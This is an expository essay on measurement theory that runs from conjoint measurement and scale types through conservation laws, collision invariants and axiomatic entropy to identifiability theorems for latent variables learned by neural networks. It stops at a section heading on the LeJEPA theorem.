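The ranks rise along every row and down every column. So the heavier of two carts ranks higher at any shared speed, and the faster of two speeds ranks higher for any given cart. Narens and Luce call this independence. It gives an order for the carts and an order for the speeds, but it isn't enough for an additive scale.

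The further condition is double cancellation. In the table, the light cart at moderate speed beats the middle cart at slow speed (3 against 2). The middle cart at fast speed beats the heavy cart at moderate speed (8 against 7). Suppose each cart and each speed has a number, and the sum of the two numbers determines the rank. Then

light + moderate > middle + slow

middle + fast > heavy + moderate.

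Adding these inequalities and cancelling "middle" and "moderate" from both sides leaves light + fast > heavy + slow. This matches the table, where the corresponding values are 6 and 4.

If the experimenter had found those two ranks swapped, the ranks would still increase along every row and column. But no numbers assigned to the carts and speeds could then produce the ranking by addition. Rescaling momentum with an increasing function would not help, because it would leave the ranks unchanged. A table of ranks can therefore rule out an additive scale without measurements of mass or speed.

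Double cancellation alone doesn't guarantee a scale. Narens and Luce's sufficient conditions also include an Archimedean axiom and solvability, which requires that an experimenter can always match one combination by adjusting a factor of another. Matching lets us construct equal steps. A 2-kilogram cart at 1 metre per second stops a 1-kilogram cart at 2 metres per second, so going from 1 to 2 kilograms has the same effect as going from 1 to 2 metres per second. A 4-kilogram cart at 1 metre per second stops a 2-kilogram cart at 2 metres per second, so going from 2 to 4 kilograms also has that effect, and the two mass steps are equal. Numbering the steps gives 0, 1 and 2 for masses of 1, 2 and 4 kilograms. This scale is the logarithm of mass, and it makes momentum additive because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

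Eric Holman's 1971 construction turns such matches into a joining operation on one factor. To join masses of 3 and 2 kilograms, it uses 1 kilogram and 1 metre per second as reference points. It first matches the 2-kilogram mass to a speed of 2 metres per second, because a 1-kilogram cart at that speed stops a 2-kilogram cart moving at 1 metre per second. It then finds the cart that, at 1 metre per second, stops a 3-kilogram cart moving at 2 metres per second. That cart has a mass of 6 kilograms, whereas putting the two original masses in one pan gives 5. So even mass has two joining operations, one under which masses add and one under which their logarithms add.

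### What the order of pairs leaves open

The scales for the two factors have the same unit but separate zeros. We can multiply both scales by the same positive number and then add a constant to each, and the two constants can differ. Adding a constant to the logarithm of mass only changes the unit of mass, for example from kilograms to grams, and does not affect the ranking.

The multiplier has to be the same for both factors because it controls how mass trades off against speed. Doubling only the numbers for speed would rank the carts by mv², and so by kinetic energy, instead of by momentum, mv. This can change the order. If the carts in the table have masses of 1, 2 and 4 kilograms and speeds of 1, 3 and 7 metres per second, the heavy cart at slow speed has more momentum than the light cart at moderate speed (4 against 3) but less kinetic energy (2 joules against 4.5). Doubling the numbers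 for both factors ranks the carts by m²v², the square of momentum, which gives the original order. The order of pairs can therefore distinguish momentum from kinetic energy, but not from the square of momentum.

A small table constrains the scales less. If the heavy cart had a mass of 3.5 kilograms instead of 4, all nine ranks would be the same. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* studies when a finite set of comparisons is still enough to fix the scales, up to the choice of a shared unit and a separate zero for each scale.

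Mass now has one scale from the balance and another from collisions. Luce (1965), in *A "Fundamental" Axiomatization of Multiplicative Power Relations Among Three Variables*, shows that the two sets of axioms by themselves imply only that each scale is a strictly monotonic function of the other. This means that the two scales rank objects either in the same order or in exactly the reverse order.

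Luce's solution is an axiom that links them. It requires two fixed non-zero whole numbers, r and s, such that for any mass a, any speed p and any positive whole numbers i and j,

(iʳa, jˢp) is equivalent to (jʳa, iˢp).

For momentum, both r and s are 1. Doubling the mass and tripling the speed gives as much momentum as tripling the mass and doubling the speed. For kinetic energy, r is 2 and s is 1, so four times the mass at three times the speed has as much kinetic energy as nine times the mass at twice the speed.

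To see what follows, let U be the scale for mass and V the scale for speed that come from ranking the pairs, written so that the product UV gives the order. The axiom implies that

U(iʳa) / U(jʳa) = V(iˢp) / V(jˢp).

The left side doesn't involve p and the right side doesn't involve a, so the ratio depends only on i and j. Multiplying any mass by k therefore multiplies U by a factor F(k) that depends only on k. Making a mass k times heavier and then l times heavier gives F(kl) = F(k)F(l), and the only strictly monotonic functions with this property are powers. So U is a constant times a power of ordinary mass, and V is a constant times a power of ordinary speed. The ratio of the two exponents has to be a rational number, and Luce knew of no exception in classical physics.

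Narens and Luce later used a simpler link, which they called distribution. If mass a at speed p matches mass c at speed q, and mass b at p matches mass d at q, then a and b together at p must match c and d together at q. For momentum, 2 kilograms at 3 metres per second matches 3 kilograms at 2, and 4 kilograms at 3 matches 6 kilograms at 2. Joining the masses gives 6 kilograms at 3 and 9 kilograms at 2, which also match.

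Relativistic velocity fails this test when distance depends on velocity and time. Moving at 0.5c for 1.2 seconds covers the same distance as moving at 0.6c for 1 second. Joining each velocity with itself gives 0.8c and about 0.88c, and the distances over the same times then differ, at 0.96 and about 0.88 light-seconds. So ranking by distance gives a power of velocity, while joining velocities gives rapidity, which is not a power of velocity. In 1996 Luce knew of no effective account of how the two structures fit together in such cases.

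Even familiar ratio scales can depend on a choice of exponent. A density scale comes from ranking samples by mass, which depends on their substance and volume. Narens and Luce point out that the square of density would represent this order equally well if volume were squared too. Physicists fix the exponent by keeping volume on its usual additive scale. The meaning of "twice as dense" therefore depends on how volumes join, even though densities themselves cannot be joined.

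### How many kinds of scale there are

Stevens listed ordinal, interval and ratio scales because they were the ones in use. Narens later showed that there are few alternatives, by classifying structures by their symmetries. A symmetry replaces each thing with another of the same kind and leaves every relation intact. Doubling every mass is a symmetry of weights on a balance, because if a and b together balance c, they still do after all three have doubled. Squaring every mass is not a symmetry, because it doesn't preserve sums.

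Two numbers describe how freely the symmetries can move things. The degree of homogeneity is the largest number of things that some symmetry can always move to any other places in the same order. The degree of uniqueness is the smallest number of things whose new places determine where everything else goes. For mass with its joining operation, both are 1. A symmetry can take 1 kilogram to any other mass, and if it takes 1 kilogram to 5 kilograms, it multiplies every mass by five. For temperature on an interval scale, both are 2, because two temperatures fix the zero and the unit. For order alone, both are infinite.

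*Symmetry, Scale Types, and Generalizations of Classical Physical Measurement* (Luce and Narens, 1983) reports that, for attributes whose values form a continuous range like the real numbers, the two numbers can't be greater than 2 when they are equal and finite. Theodore Alper then showed that if the numbers are finite but unequal, and homogeneity is at least 1, they must be 1 and 2. In that case, one may add any constant to the scale values but multiply them only by powers of one fixed number, such as powers of 2. So structures with this much symmetry have no scale type between an interval scale and a bare ranking.

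The theorem doesn't cover every quantity. Suppose joining means pouring two amounts into a tank that holds at most 1 litre. A third of a litre can be joined with an equal amount, but two thirds can't, so no symmetry can move one to the other, and the degree of homogeneity is zero. Narens and Luce say that the classification of such structures is wide open. Amounts in the tank can still add, though, as probabilities can.

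A ratio scale also doesn't guarantee addition. For an operation with a ratio scale, Narens and Luce show that the readings x and y must combine by a rule of the form y·f(x/y), where f(z) increases with z and f(z)/z decreases. Ordinary addition has f(z) = z + 1, right-angle joining has √(z² + 1), and resistance in parallel has z/(z + 1). The rule x + y + √(xy) also has this form, and doubling both readings doubles the result, so ratios are meaningful. But this operation isn't associative, so no rescaling makes it additive. Joining 1 with 1 and then joining the result with 4 gives 10.46, while joining 1 with the result of joining 1 and 4 gives 10.65.

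Two models can therefore rank things identically even though their readings add under different joining operations. Suppose one model's latent reading for a resistor is its resistance, R, and another's is −1/R. Both readings rise with resistance, so they rank resistors in the same order, but the first model's readings add in series and the second's add in parallel. Suppose each model must then choose the pair of resistors with the highest total reading, either 1 and 9 ohms or 4 and 4 ohms. The first model's totals are 10 and 8, so it picks the unequal pair. The second model's totals are −1.11 and −0.5, so it picks the equal pair. Each model picks the pair with the greater resistance in the circuit where its readings add, with 10 ohms against 8 in series and 2 ohms against 0.9 in parallel.

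## How conservation laws single out additive quantities

A ranking of resistors does not determine whether their readings should add in series or in parallel. Interactions between objects can narrow such choices, because most sums change when objects collide or exchange energy, and only a few stay constant. An additive conserved quantity has a value for each part of a system, and the sum of these values does not change when the parts interact. Energy, momentum and electric charge are the usual examples.

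### One system alone, and two that exchange energy

When a pendulum swings without friction, its energy E is constant, and so is every function of E, such as E² or ln E. The function doesn't have to be increasing. Suppose a model assigns readings of 7, 2 and 5 to three pendulums with energies of 1, 2 and 3 joules. Each reading doesn't change as its pendulum swings, so all three are conserved, but they don't rank the pendulums by energy. Conservation in one isolated system therefore shows at most which states have equal energy, which is less information than a ranking.

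We learn more if a weak spring lets two of the pendulums exchange energy. Suppose they start with 1 and 3 joules and later have 2 each. The energies sum to 4 both times, but their squares sum to 10 and then to 8, and their natural logarithms to 1.10 and then to 1.39.

To see which functions survive, suppose that h(E₁) + h(E₂) stays constant through every exchange that keeps E₁ + E₂ constant. One such exchange moves all the energy into one pendulum, so

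h(x) + h(y) = h(x + y) + h(0).

Writing k(x) for h(x) − h(0) turns this into k(x) + k(y) = k(x + y), which is Cauchy's functional equation. Its only continuous solutions are k(x) = cx. So h(E) is cE plus a constant, and the exchanges determine h except for its unit and zero. The zero is undetermined because the number of pendulums never changes, so adding 5 to both readings adds 10 to the total before and after an exchange.

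### Combining readings by an unknown rule

We assumed in that calculation that the readings should be added. A model might instead use some other rule, F(x, y), to get the reading of a whole from the readings of its two parts. Suppose that F depends only on these two readings, is continuous, strictly increases with each reading, and is associative. Associativity should hold if the reading describes the whole system, since three carts have the same combined reading however we group them.

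The mathematician János Aczél proved that every such rule is addition after a rescaling:

F(x, y) = f⁻¹(f(x) + f(y)),

where f is continuous and strictly monotonic. If the original total is conserved, then f of that total is conserved too, and it adds. *Lattices and Their Consistent Quantification* (2017) calls the switch to the new numbers "regraduation".

Couceiro and Marichal (2011) prove a more general version in *Aczélian n-ary semigroups* by counting copies, as an experimenter does with a pan balance. They choose a unit c for which two copies together have a higher reading than one. The number assigned to x is then the greatest lower bound of the fractions (p − q)/k for which p copies of c have a higher reading than k copies of x joined with q copies of c. Including the q copies allows for negative quantities such as charge.

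Continuity replaces the Archimedean axiom here. If repeatedly joining c to x never took the reading past some bound inside the range, the readings would approach a limit. By continuity, joining c to that limit would leave it unchanged, which is impossible because joining c always raises a reading. The resulting f is unique up to a constant factor, so its values are on a ratio scale. Joining fixes the zero, which exchanges between two pendulums left undetermined.

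For example, one measure of unpredictability is the chance that two trials give different results, which is 0.5 for tosses of a fair coin. Two coins tossed together have four equally likely results, so the chance that two such double tosses differ is 0.75. These numbers combine by the rule x + y − xy. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (Korbel, 2026) gives the general rule for this family of measures, the Tsallis entropies, and notes that the Rényi entropies are monotonic functions of them and add for independent systems. Here the rescaling is −ln(1 − x), which gives 0.69 for one coin and 1.39 for two.

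Many rules fail the conditions. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) points out that a continuous, strictly increasing rule is never associative if it returns x whenever both parts have the value x. The ordinary average is one such rule. Kiss (2026), in *On noncontinuous bisymmetric strictly monotone operations*, shows that a weighted sum with non-zero weights is associative only if both weights are 1. So if a model predicts 0.9x + 0.9y for joined objects, no rescaling can turn its rule into addition.

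Kiss also shows that a joining rule can be associative and strictly increasing without being continuous. In one of his examples, joining 1.2 to a reading just below 1.5 gives just under 2.2, but joining it to exactly 1.5 gives 2.7. The rule is still addition after a rescaling, but the rescaling has a jump at 1.5, so an investigator who tries only smooth rescalings would miss the additive structure.

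### Masses from collisions

*Johann Bernoulli's analysis of elastic collisions* (2026) describes a way of teaching mechanics that the physicist Arnold Arons associates with Ernst Mach. It starts with a spring compressed between two carts. When the spring expands, the carts fly apart, and the ratio of their velocity changes is fixed for that pair of carts. The teacher defines the ratio of their masses as the inverse of that ratio and introduces force only later.

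When two carts collide, the changes in their velocities give the ratio of their masses. If cart A's velocity changes by −0.6 metres per second and cart B's by +0.3, B has twice A's mass because its velocity changed half as much. This requires no balance or ranking of carts, because velocities already have a scale on which ratios of differences are meaningful. *Various representations of the quantity Newton called inertial mass* (2012) compares Mach's definition, from 1867, with one by Hermann Weyl that starts from the conservation of momentum. The two have much in common, since equal and opposite forces, added up over time, give equal and opposite changes in momentum.

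The mass ratios found from collisions between different pairs of carts must also be consistent. If B has twice A's mass and C has 1.5 times B's, then C must have three times A's. Otherwise, one number per cart could not represent the results. *An improvement of Mach's definition of mass* (Zanchini and Barletta, 2006) uses a version of Newton's third law to prove that the ratio of two masses doesn't depend on the body chosen as a reference.

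None of this shows that masses add. If we lock A and B together, the pair acts as a new cart, and we need another collision to measure its mass. Suppose it collides with a third cart, D, which has the same mass as A. If D's velocity changes by −0.6 and the pair's changes by +0.2, the pair has three times A's mass, which is the sum of A's mass, 1, and B's mass, 2. If masses instead combined like the lengths of rods at a right angle, the pair's mass would be √(1² + 2²) = √5, or about 2.24, and its velocity would change by about 0.27 for the same change in D's velocity.

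Addition follows from the pairwise rule if the effects of separate interactions on a cart also add. Suppose D gives an amount of momentum P to A, and the lock passes an amount Q on from A to B. Both locked carts undergo the same velocity change, Δv, so

m_A Δv = P − Q and m_B Δv = Q.

Adding the equations gives (m_A + m_B)Δv = P. The lock's impulses on the two carts cancel, so the pair behaves as one cart with the combined mass. In the example, P is 0.6 and Q is 0.4, in units of A's mass times metres per second.

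Another approach defines mass by counting. In *Physical Determination of the Action* (2013), two bodies have equal mass if they meet head-on at equal speeds and both rebound with their velocities reversed. *Operationalization of Basic Observables in Mechanics* (2015) measures a body's inertia by the number of standard elements in an equally massive composite. The masses of these composites add by definition, but experiments still have to show that if one body matches two elements and another matches three, the two bodies joined match five.

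We learn very little from the conservation of mass in ordinary collisions, because each cart keeps its own mass. The sum of the squared masses is therefore constant too, as is the sum of any other function of mass. This changes if mass can pass between objects. Degond and Liu (2024), in *Binary particle collisions with mass exchange*, study particles whose masses are whole multiples of a smallest unit and that can trade units when they collide. If particles of 2 and 4 units become two particles of 3 units, the masses still sum to 6, but the sum of their squares falls from 20 to 18. If every such trade can occur, the only functions of mass m with a constant sum have the form am + b. The constant b can take any value because the number of particles never changes in these collisions. Degond and Liu exclude complete mergers and break-ups, which could not conserve both momentum and energy.

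### Which sums survive every collision

A collision invariant is a function of velocity whose sum over the colliding particles is the same before and after the collision. Ludwig Boltzmann studied these functions in his theory of gases, and a theorem gives all of them for collisions between equal particles.

Suppose two equal, smooth disks with velocities v and w collide elastically on a table. Let n be the direction of the line between their centres, as a vector of length 1. The new velocities are

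v′ = v − [(v − w) · n]n and w′ = w + [(v − w) · n]n.

In other words, the disks swap the parts of their velocities that lie along the line between their centres and keep the sideways parts. The theorem says that if φ(v′) + φ(w′) = φ(v) + φ(w) for all velocities and all directions n, then

φ(v) = a + b · v + c|v|².

The constant a corresponds to the number of particles, b · v is a combination of the components of momentum, and c|v|² is proportional to kinetic energy. A single collision excludes many other candidates. If a disk moving at (2, 0) hits a resting disk at an angle of 45 degrees, the disks leave at (1, 1) and (1, −1).

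| Quantity for each disk | Sum before | Sum after |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity along the first axis | 2 | 2 |
| Square of the speed | 4 | 4 |
| Speed | 2 | 2.83 |
| Square of the velocity along the first axis | 4 | 2 |
| Fourth power of the speed | 16 | 8 |

The theorem requires φ to be reasonably regular. Saint-Raymond and Wilkinson (2015), in *On Collision Invariants for Linear Scattering*, credit Boltzmann with the proof for smooth functions and Grönwall with the proof for continuous ones. Their proof requires only that φ be measurable, a very weak condition that excludes little besides functions that can't be written down explicitly. But they assume that the sum is constant in every possible collision, whereas an earlier proof by Arkeryd allowed a negligible set of exceptions.

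Their proof starts from the fact that collisions can turn a pair of velocities into any other pair with the same total momentum and the same total kinetic energy. Someone moving with the centre of mass sees the disks approach at equal speeds and leave at the same speeds, and the right angle of impact can send them off in any direction. The sum φ(v) + φ(w) is the same for all these pairs, so it can depend only on the two totals. We can subtract a constant from φ to make φ(0) zero. Writing Φ for the sum as a function of the two totals then gives

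Φ(v, |v|²) + Φ(w, |w|²) = Φ(v + w, |v|² + |w|²).

This is a form of Cauchy's equation again, now with momentum and energy as its inputs, and its measurable solutions are linear in both.

The theorem fails on a straight track. There, n can only point forwards or backwards, and the formulas reduce to v′ = w and w′ = v, so balls of equal mass swap velocities. The sum of any function of velocity therefore stays the same. For example, if the balls arrive at 3 and 1 metres per second, they leave at 1 and 3, and the sum of the cubes is 28 both times. However many of these collisions a model was trained on, they would give it no evidence favouring momentum over the sum of the cubed velocities. One collision between balls of different masses would provide such evidence. If a ball of mass 1 moving at 3 metres per second hits a resting ball of mass 2, they leave at −1 and 2. Mass times velocity totals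 3 before and after, and mass times velocity squared totals 9, but mass times velocity cubed falls from 27 to 15.

Saint-Raymond and Wilkinson also extend the theorem to particles that aren't round. The invariants then include rotational energy, and an arbitrary function of each particle's orientation replaces the constant a. An instantaneous collision changes how fast a particle turns without changing which way it points, so collisions can't constrain that function. Similarly, if interactions never change an attribute, such as the mass of an ordinary cart, we can't infer its scale from the conservation of its sum.

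### Additive numbers from particle reactions

Particle physicists have found additive quantities that cannot be weighed. Schulte and Drew (2013), in *An Algorithmic Proof That The Family Conservation Laws Are Optimal*, wrote a program that recovers several of them from a list of 205 reactions. The program represents each reaction as a list of 193 whole numbers, one for each kind of particle. Each number is how many particles of that kind go in minus how many come out. A candidate quantity is also a list of 193 numbers, one for each kind of particle. A reaction conserves the quantity exactly when the products of the matching entries in the two lists add up to zero.

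For example, a muon decays into an electron, a muon neutrino and an electron antineutrino. The muon's charge is −1, and the products' charges are −1, 0 and 0, which also sum to −1. The electron and its neutrino each have an electron number of 1, and their antiparticles have −1, so the total is 0 before the decay and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 after it.

Only 11 of the particles have no known decay. Schulte and Drew prove that the decays of the other 182 are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, because a particle can decay only into lighter ones. Each independent reaction removes one dimension from the space of possible conserved quantities, so at most 11 dimensions are left. The remaining reactions reduce this to five. Charge, baryon number (which counts protons, neutrons and related particles), electron number, muon number and tau number span this space, so every other quantity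 conserved in all the reactions is a linear combination of these five.

The reactions alone don't single out these five quantities, because any five independent combinations of them forbid exactly the same reactions. For example, every reaction also conserves charge plus baryon number, which is 2 for a proton, 1 for a neutron and −1 for an electron. To choose among the combinations, Schulte and Drew take charge as given and require that no particle have a non-zero value for more than one of the other four quantities. This rules out charge plus baryon number, because the electron has non-zero values for both it and electron number. With this condition, the data determine the four particle families uniquely, and a search for the smallest numbers recovers the standard values up to sign.

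Neutrino oscillation reduces the number of independent conserved quantities from five to three. In 1998, physicists at the Super-Kamiokande detector reported strong evidence that muon neutrinos turn into another kind in flight, and later experiments found that electron neutrinos from the Sun also change. If we add two such changes to the list, muon neutrino to tau neutrino and electron neutrino to muon neutrino, a conserved quantity must have the same value for all three neutrinos. The three that remain are charge, baryon number and the total of the three lepton numbers.

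Schulte and Drew's uniqueness theorem no longer applies because it assumes at least three families besides charge, but the family condition still works. Checking it on pions, protons, neutrons, Σ⁻ particles, electrons and neutrinos shows that only baryon number and total lepton number satisfy it, up to a choice of units and sign. The separate lepton numbers remain excellent approximations in reactions where neutrinos don't travel far. A program given only those reactions would find laws that fit all its data but fail when neutrinos travel farther.

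A conservation law can also be missed when the data leave out a particle. Schulte's *Simultaneous Discovery of Conservation Laws and Hidden Particles With Smith Matrix Decomposition* gives an example with two reactions. In one, a particle K becomes a particle μ. In the other, two K particles collide and survive, producing two μ particles. The first reaction requires K and μ to have equal values, and the second requires μ to have the value zero, so no non-zero quantity is conserved. If the second reaction also produces an unseen particle with the value −2, both K and μ can have the value 1. Schulte's program adds hidden particles when they allow the laws to forbid more unobserved reactions. On accelerator data, it infers the electron antineutrino.

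### Additive entropy from an ordering

Entropy isn't conserved, since it rises in irreversible processes. But Lieb and Yngvason (1999), in *The Physics and Mathematics of the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, derive an additive scale for it from an ordering, a way of combining systems and a way of changing their size, which resemble the ingredients of the extensive axioms.

In this ordering, a state Y is accessible from X if some device can change X into Y and return to its own initial state, with no other lasting change except that a weight may have risen or fallen. The process can be violent, as when a gas bursts into a larger container. The gas can't get back to its original state under the same rules. A machine can use the weight to squeeze it to its original volume, but the gas then has more energy than it had originally.

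This ordering obeys six axioms, along with the hypothesis that for any two states of a system, at least one is accessible from the other. Under the axioms, for example, if X can become X′ and Y can become Y′, then both changes can happen side by side. Scaling both states by the same amount preserves accessibility, and a system can be divided into portions and recombined. A stability axiom excludes effects from arbitrarily small additions, so if X can become Y with the help of ever smaller specks of dust, it can also do so without any.

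These axioms imply a cancellation law, which has the same role here as monotonicity does for a balance. The law says that if X and Z together can become Y and Z, then X alone can become Y. To see why, note that half of X and half of Z can become half of Y and half of Z. The same half of Z can then be reused to convert the other half of X, so X can become Y with only half of Z present. Repeating the argument reduces the amount of Z needed to a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. By the stability axiom, X can therefore become Y without any Z.

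To build the scale, Lieb and Yngvason assign entropies of 0 and 1 to two reference states, X₀ and X₁, where X₁ is accessible from X₀ but not the reverse. The entropy of any state X between them is the largest λ for which a fraction λ of the system in state X₁ and a fraction 1 − λ in state X₀ can together become X.

Water is a good example if we treat its heat capacity as constant. The reference states are a kilogram of water at 0 degrees Celsius and a kilogram at 100 degrees. Mixing half a kilogram of each gives water at 50 degrees, but this is irreversible. An ideal heat engine running between the two halves would instead raise a weight and leave all the water at about 46 degrees, and running the engine backwards would restore the original halves. The resulting kilogram of water therefore has an entropy of 0.5 on this scale.

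Lieb and Yngvason's *The Mathematical Structure of the Second Law of Thermodynamics* proves that the scale is unique up to the choice of unit and zero. Any other additive entropy function must also put X at the fraction λ of the way from X₀ to X₁, because λ depends only on which changes are possible. Every alternative therefore comes from choosing different values for X₀ and X₁.

As with the pendulums, compound systems are needed to single out the additive quantity, because any increasing function of entropy would order one system's states the same way. Suppose the entropy of one part of a compound system rises from 1 to 2 while that of another falls from 5 to 4.5. The total rises from 6 to 6.5, so the change is possible if the states are comparable. If we added the squares instead, the total would fall from 26 to 24.25, and we would wrongly conclude that the change is impossible. Lieb and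 Yngvason find it remarkable that one shared unit makes entropies add across systems as unrelated as a tank of gas and a block of metal. If no process converts one substance into another, the zero of entropy can still be chosen separately for each substance.

The ordering may determine less outside equilibrium. *Axiomatic relation between thermodynamic and information-theoretic entropies* (Weilenmann, Kraemer and colleagues, 2017) applies the same framework to states of information. It recovers the standard information-theoretic entropy for states that satisfy all the axioms, but only a lower and an upper bound for other states. For a source that produces three symbols with probabilities of a half, a quarter and a quarter, the bounds are 1 and 1.58 bits.

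### Combinations that remain open

If two quantities are additive and conserved, so is every linear combination of them. A latent variable could therefore pass every test of addition and conservation without being energy or momentum. Suppose its value for a cart is the kinetic energy in joules plus three times the momentum in kilogram metres per second. A 1-kilogram cart moving right at 2 metres per second has a value of 2 + 6 = 8, and the same cart moving left at that speed has a value of 2 − 6 = −4. These values add over carts, and their total stays the same in every elastic collision, but they don't rank carts by energy, since the cart has 2 joules of kinetic energy in both cases.

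As with the particle families, we need a further condition to choose one combination. In mechanics, we can require that the reading stay the same when the whole scene is rotated. Rotation changes the direction of momentum but leaves kinetic energy unchanged, so this condition removes the term b · v from the collision invariants. The remaining invariant is a + c|v|², where the constant a adds a term proportional to the number of particles. We can remove that constant by using a state whose value is known to be zero, such as a particle at rest for kinetic energy, but the choice of unit always remains open.

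### Energy that belongs to no single part

Aczél's theorem assumes that the parts' readings determine the reading of the whole. This assumption fails for energy whenever the parts act on each other. Two carts joined by a stretched spring have more energy than the two carts alone, and how much more depends on the distance between them. The energies add up again if we count the spring as a third part, but that divides the system differently.

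In *Dynamics and Thermodynamics of Systems with Long Range Interactions*, Dauxois, Ruffo and colleagues give an example in which the missing energy is as large as the energies of the parts. Each of N small magnets points up (+1) or down (−1) and interacts equally with every other. The energy is −JM²/N, where M is the sum of these values and J is a constant. Suppose there are 100 magnets, J is 1, the left half all point up and the right half all point down. Each half has an energy of −25, which adds up to −50, but M is 0 for the whole, so the total energy is 0.

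No rescaling can make this energy additive over the two halves. If all 100 magnets point up, each half still has an energy of −25, but the whole has −100. The same two energies can therefore occur with different totals, so no rule F(x, y) gives the total from the energies of the halves, as a rescaling would require. The total energy is conserved in both cases, so a conserved quantity need not be additive over the chosen parts. The energy is proportional to the number of magnets, N, when they all point up, but Dauxois and colleagues call that property extensivity and distinguish it from additivity.

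In most everyday matter, forces between particles have a short range, so two large blocks in contact interact only near their shared surface. The energy of this interaction is small compared with the energy inside the blocks, but it matters more in small systems, as *Statistical Mechanics of systems with long range interactions* (2008) notes. When two equal water droplets merge, their total surface area and surface energy both fall by about 21 percent. This change is negligible for a bucket of water but not for a cluster of a few dozen molecules.

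Gravity has a long range, and larger systems depart further from additivity. For a potential energy that falls off as 1/r^α in three dimensions, Dauxois and colleagues show that distant particles dominate if α is less than 3, and for gravity α is 1. At fixed density, the gravitational energy of a uniform ball grows as its volume to the power of 5/3. Doubling the volume multiplies the energy by about 3.2, whereas the energies of two separate balls would sum to only twice that of one. Gravity can also stop entropy from growing in proportion to volume. Lieb and Yngvason exclude stars from their theory because a star's properties don't scale in proportion to its size, and Oppenheim, in *Thermodynamics with long-range interactions*, finds that the entropy of a gravitating fluid grows less like its volume and more like its surface area as the interactions become stronger.

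Even mass is only approximately additive, because a bound system's mass includes its interaction energy. A deuteron, which is a proton and a neutron bound together, has about 0.1 percent less mass than the two particles apart. For carts on a track, the difference is far too small to measure, so a model can treat their masses as additive. If springs or magnets connect the carts, their individual energies don't add up to the total, because the total also includes the interaction energy of each pair. Ten such carts form 45 pairs, and a model with one energy value per cart will get the total wrong unless it also represents the pair energies.

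## What training objectives fix about the scale of a latent variable

A network trained on video of colliding carts receives pixels, not masses or energies. Conservation laws limit which quantities are additive across the carts, but the network learns whatever quantities lower its training loss, and many functions of mass might lower it equally well. Mathematicians can sometimes prove exactly which functions do.

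Such a proof is an identifiability theorem. It assumes that the world has true latent variables z, that an unknown function g turns them into observations x = g(z), and that an encoder turns the observations into readings. Under the general definition in *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (2022), training identifies the latents up to a class A of invertible functions if the readings equal a(z) for some a in A. For example, if A consists of all strictly increasing functions of a single latent, training has fixed only an ordinal scale.

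A uniqueness theorem does the same for a measurement. Any two additive assignments of mass differ only by a positive factor, so for mass, A contains only multiplication by positive numbers. The evidence for that theorem is how a balance behaves when objects share a pan, whereas for a learned variable it is the data distribution and the training objective, together with assumptions about z and g.

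### From order alone to linear recovery

Suppose every image in a dataset depends only on the mass m of one object, and g maps the latent variable to an image. If the latent variable were m³ instead, g could first take its cube root and produce the same images. However many images we have, we cannot tell whether the latent variable is m or m³ unless an assumption about g or the latent variable rules one out.

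With several latents, a reading may also mix them. Nonlinear independent component analysis tries to recover independent latents from an unknown nonlinear mixture. In 1999 Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that independence alone is not enough to identify them. For example, two independent latents can be rescaled so that each follows the same Gaussian distribution (the bell curve). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees then gives two new independent variables, each a mixture of the originals.

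Extra structure in the data can rule out such mixtures. *Causal Representation Learning Made Identifiable by Grouping of Observational Variables* (2023) uses known groups of observed variables and recovers each latent up to relabelling and an invertible function. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) also describes weaker results that separate only blocks of latents, where mass and size, for example, might stay mixed with each other but not with colour. A continuous invertible function of one real variable always rises or always falls, so recovering a latent up to such a function fixes its order up to direction. One labelled comparison between a light and a heavy object would settle the direction.

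Slow feature analysis, which Laurenz Wiskott and Terrence Sejnowski introduced in 2002, uses time instead of groups. It looks for uncorrelated functions of the observations, each with mean zero and variance one, that change as slowly as possible. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) explains that the slowest such function of an independent latent under constant noise is monotonic, so it again recovers the order of the latent's values, up to a reversal.

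Recovering each latent up to a constant factor requires stronger assumptions than recovering it up to an arbitrary function. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) starts from the weaker result and adds the assumption that observations are linear in the latents. If the encoder is also linear, the arbitrary function can only be multiplication by a constant. For example, a model that must produce an observation of 3m could store m/2 and multiply it by 6, but it could not store m³. *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* (2023) also recovers latents up to a constant factor, using the structure of the training tasks.

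This apparent ratio scale comes from the format of the data. A sensor whose output is proportional to mass leads to a latent proportional to mass, while one that reports in decibels leads to a logarithmic latent. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei, 2026) applies a linear model to measurements of single cells, where a latent might be the activity of a group of genes. If the measurements were converted to logarithms first, a different function of that activity would fit the linear model.

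Other theorems determine the latents only up to a linear mixture. *Beyond DAGs* (2024) proves such a theorem for contrastive training, which gives paired items similar readings and unpaired items different ones. The theorem assumes that the probability of a pair falls exponentially with the distance between its latents. In latent factor models the zero point is also undetermined, and *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) follows the common practice of normalising the latents by convention before examining what else is undetermined.

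The table compares these results. The bottom two rows are for LeJEPA, a training method for world models, and DSReg, an extension of LeJEPA.

| Assumption | Transformations left open | Matching scale type |
|---|---|---|
| Independent latents and an arbitrary g | Mixtures of different latents | None |
| Extra structure, such as known groups of observed variables | Relabelling, and an invertible function of each latent | Ordinal, up to direction |
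| Independent latents that change at different speeds under constant noise | Relabelling, and a monotonic function of each latent | Ordinal, up to direction |
| Latents already separated, and observations linear in them | Relabelling, and a non-zero factor for each latent | Ratio, up to sign |
| Latent factor model before normalisation | Invertible linear maps of all the latents, and shifts | Interval, once someone separates the latents |
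| Gaussian latents that all drift by the same linear rule (LeJEPA) | Rotations and reflections | Interval, once someone separates the latents |
| The same, where each latent affects a different set of observed variables (DSReg) | Relabelling and changes of sign | Interval, up to direction |

The LeJEPA rows get only an interval scale, even though rotations and changes of sign leave no unit to choose, because the theorem standardises each latent to a mean of zero and a variance of one. If temperatures average 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 5, then 30 degrees becomes 2. Converting that 2 back to degrees requires the mean and the standard deviation, which are the zero and the unit of the standardised scale.

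### The LeJEPA theorem

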